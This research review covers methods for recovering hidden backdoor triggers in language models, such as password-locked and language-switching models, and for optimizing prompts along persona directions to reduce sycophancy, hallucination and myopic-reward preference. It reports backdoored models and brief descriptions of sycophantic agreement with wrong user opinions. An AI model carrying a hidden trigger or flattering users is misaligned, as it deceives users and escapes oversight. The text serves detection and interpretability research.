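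Real backdoors are often less strict than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a five-token trigger, then tested them on random subsets of its tokens. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a very small Gemma model. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. So whether a search gets a partial signal depends on the model. Testing "blooming" and "flower" separately would show whether the password models give one.

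The missing signal also can't explain why both methods usually failed on the one-token password. Part of the reason may be that the objective rewards any text that causes wrong answers, whether or not it contains the password. Some of EPO's texts inserted a new question before the original one, so the model answered the wrong question. Others set an unrelated task, and one that mentioned Japanese women caused wrong answers for no apparent reason.

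A 2023 contest on finding planted triggers had the same problem. Participants received Pythia models and the outputs that the hidden triggers produced. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding text that produced the outputs was much easier than finding the planted triggers. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best recovered triggers had a similarity score of about 0.17 with the true ones, while random guesses scored 0.14.

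### Replacing the output with a direction

Graham and colleagues suspected that an output was too indirect a target, so they tried a direction inside the audit model instead. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose learned weights form a direction, to recognize the audit trigger from examples in the model's training data. They then used EPO to search for text with a high projection onto that direction.

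The new texts were much closer to the intended trigger, and they made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. This is the clearest result in the trigger task. The earlier 0% isn't directly comparable, because it measured how often GPT-4o mistook a text for a real trigger.

The choice of target seems to have mattered far more than the fluency penalty. EPO, which has the penalty, and GCG, which doesn't, both mostly failed when optimizing for the same outputs. EPO succeeded when its target was changed to the probe direction, with a fluency penalty in both cases. Graham and colleagues don't report GCG's results with the probe direction, so it is unclear whether the penalty helps once the target is good.

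The probe needed examples of the trigger, however, and someone who has those doesn't need to search for it. The experiment confirms that EPO can turn a suitable direction back into recognizable text, but it doesn't show how to get such a direction for an unknown trigger.

Examples of a planted behaviour may not be enough to recover its trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. They trained probes on ordinary English and French sentences. These probes classified the triggered text as English at many of the middle and later layers, even though disrupting the activations at the last token in those layers stopped the switch. A search guided by such a probe would probably produce ordinary French and miss the Latin trigger.

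A direction that detects a trigger may also fail to control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that SAE features could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly in similar language-switching models but did not necessarily control the output. The audit direction did both, since the text resembled the trigger and produced the behaviour.

Methods that aren't given the trigger can look for traces of it in the model's memorized training data or its weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues get a model to reproduce parts of its training data, then check recurring strings for signs of a trigger, such as unusual attention patterns. They detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a model's weights with those of clean versions and ranks every token by how unusually fine-tuning changed the early layers'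 response to it. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above normal on triggering prompts and 3.7 on near misses. The password search seems to have lacked a graded signal like this, which an optimizer might be able to follow.

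### Building a persona direction

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, also search for text along directions built from labelled examples, but the behaviours are ones that ordinary models already show. They call these behaviours personas and look for prompts that reduce three of them:

- Sycophancy is agreeing with the user's stated opinion, even when it is wrong.
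- Hallucination is preferring a false answer to a true one.
- Myopic reward is preferring a short-term reward to a better long-term outcome.

One method computes a persona direction v in the residual stream, the list of activations passed from layer to layer. Like the refusal direction, v is a difference in activations, in this case between examples with and without the persona. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a "persona vector" like this can be extracted automatically from only a description of the trait.

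The SAE method first finds the 20 features whose average activations differ most between the two sets of examples. It then adds up their encoder directions w, each weighted by that difference:

v = Σ wᵢ · (average activation with the persona − average activation without it)

For example, if one feature averages 3.0 on sycophantic answers and 1.0 on others, and a second averages 0.5 and 0.9, then v = 2.0w₁ − 0.4w₂. Limiting the sum to 20 features should exclude many incidental differences between the two sets of answers.

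Both methods then use EPO to maximize

f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / |e(t)|

minus the usual fluency penalty. Here e(t) is the activation list at the last token, and dividing by its length prevents the search from gaining anything by merely making the activations larger. The prompts have eight tokens. During the search, Saini and colleagues combine them with batches of task questions, so a prompt has to work in many contexts.

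### Results on three models

The table shows how often each model preferred the undesirable answer. GCG optimized the output directly. The "GPT-4o" column used a method called ProTeGi, in which GPT-4o repeatedly criticized and rewrote a prompt in ordinary language. Bold marks the lowest rate in each row.

| Task and model | No prompt | Handwritten | GCG | GPT-4o | Residual stream | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
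| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5% | 70.5% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 49.9% | **49.8%** |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 56.1% | 50.6% | **50.0%** |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B | 82.0% | 80.0% | **58.7%** | 71.5% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| Hallucination, Llama | 51.5% | 50.7% | 47.0% | 48.2% | **45.1%** | 47.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 45.0% | **34.8%** | 45.1% | 47.0% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Hallucination, Gemma | 58.0% | 55.1% | 54.3% | **38.4%** | 51.2% | 49.1% |
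| Myopic reward, Llama | 54.0% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 42.5% | 38.5% | **31.5%** |
| Myopic reward, Qwen | 55.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% | **21.0%** | 38.5% | 40.5% |
| Myopic reward, Gemma | 58.0% | 38.0% | 51.5% | 47.5% | **34.5%** | 38.5% |

Saini and colleagues report as their main result that sycophancy fell from 79.24% to 49.90%. These figures are averages for Llama and Qwen with the SAE method, and they leave out Gemma, where sycophancy fell much less. With Gemma included, the average fell from 80.2% to 56.8%.

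Saini and colleagues treat 50% as perfect neutralization, because the model then does not systematically agree or disagree with the user. But a model that chose at random would also score 50%, and one that corrected every wrong opinion would score lower.

The two activation-based methods did best in five of the nine rows. Over all nine, the residual-stream method averaged 45.8%, the SAE method 46.4% and GPT-4o's rewriting 47.4%. A language model did well without access to activations, as in ContextBench's story task.

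The choice of target again mattered. When Saini and colleagues replaced the persona direction with a random one, sycophancy stayed between 74% and 85% on the three models, close to the rates with no prompt. They did not test the method without the fluency penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

### Fragments, fluent phrases and plain starting points

The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. One published prompt for Qwen mixes English with Chinese and Korean. Saini and colleagues therefore use "fluency" to mean only low cross-entropy and don't claim that their prompts are readable.

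One prompt optimized against the sycophancy direction in Llama is the phrase "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". It is readable, but nothing in it suggests sycophancy. Because the researchers know which direction they used, the example shows that a fluent optimized prompt can fail to reveal its target.

They also started some searches from a plain sentence instead of random tokens. The results were closer to ordinary language:

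| Starting sentence | Rate | Optimized prompt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's think critically and disagree if necessary. | 69.2% | think twice and ask if necessary. Yet | 56.3% |
| It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully. | 71.2% | question. It is essential to correct misconceptions | 51.7% |
| Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence. | 72.1% | Let's examine the process step by step. | 59.4% |

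In all six published pairs, the optimized prompt lowered the rate of undesirable answers by 4 to 19 points. The most natural prompt in the table left the highest rate. Greater fluency may make a prompt less effective, but results from three different starting points can't establish that.

These prompts look more interpretable partly because the researchers supplied their meaning. The phrase about correcting misconceptions was in the starting sentence, so its presence in the result isn't a discovery about the model. Their meaning also doesn't explain the improvement. "It is important to correct misconceptions" and "It is essential to correct misconceptions" mean nearly the same thing, yet the rates differ by 19 points. AutoDAN's prompts for disclosing instructions also worked much better than their wording suggests.

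Starting the search from an unrelated sentence would be a useful control. If it turned a sentence about gardening into one about disagreement, the new subject would be much better evidence of what the direction represents.

### Naming the favoured answer letter

Saini and colleagues found that some prompts, particularly those from the residual-stream method, worked in a simpler way, by including a "b". The questions have answers labelled "(A)" and "(B)", and the sycophantic answer was often A. Language models tend to repeat tokens from earlier in a text, so a "b" in the prompt makes the answer B more likely, whatever B stands for. The researchers attribute this effect to induction heads, attention heads that copy earlier patterns.

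Swapping the labels would reveal this shortcut. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer 70% of the time, and a prompt moves 20 percentage points of its answers from A to B. If the sycophantic answer is always A, the rate falls to 50%. If it is A on half of the questions and B on the rest, the rate falls to 50% on the first half and rises to 90% on the second, so the average stays at 70%.

The SAE prompts seem to rely more on meaning. Saini and colleagues report that the sycophancy prompts made words such as "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. The prompts against myopic reward made "Future", "Long" and "Wait" more likely. But one of the published SAE prompts for myopic reward also contains "Answer" and "B", and Saini and colleagues don't report how many prompts contain such a letter.

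Balancing the answer letters in the examples that define a direction may not stop the direction from favouring one letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, balanced the letters for 40 datasets, including ones on sycophancy and myopic reward. They then added each direction to the model's activations and measured how much the answers changed. The directions often still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. Results for A and B therefore need to be reported separately.

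### Does the direction represent the persona?

Saini and colleagues also examined the models' activations and found about 50 active SAE features per token in the baseline model. Adding the persona direction directly to the activations raised this to more than 150, while the SAE prompts kept it between 50 and 60. Incoherent text can therefore leave the number of active features almost normal, though the count doesn't show whether they are the usual features. With the SAE prompts, projections onto the sycophancy direction clustered near zero, and the model showed almost no preference between A and B at any layer.

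Saini and colleagues interpret this as precise control of sycophancy, but it could also mean that the model had stopped preferring any answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that directions built from labelled answers mostly track which answer the model already assigns a higher probability. They built a direction meant to favour correct answers and added it to the activations of a Gemma 3 model. It favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

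Llama and Qwen gave the sycophantic answer 72% and 86% of the time without a prompt, so a direction that contrasts sycophantic answers with others could largely reflect those existing preferences. Moving away from it would then make the two answers about equally likely and bring sycophancy close to 50%, as happened in both models. This can't explain all the results, because the rates for myopic reward fell well below 50%. Sycophancy may also have several parts, each with its own direction, a possibility that *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) discusses.

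Testing questions on which the model initially disagrees with the user could distinguish these explanations. If the direction represents sycophancy, a prompt that moves the model away from it should make agreement even less likely. If the direction represents the model's existing preferences, the same prompt should make agreement more likely.
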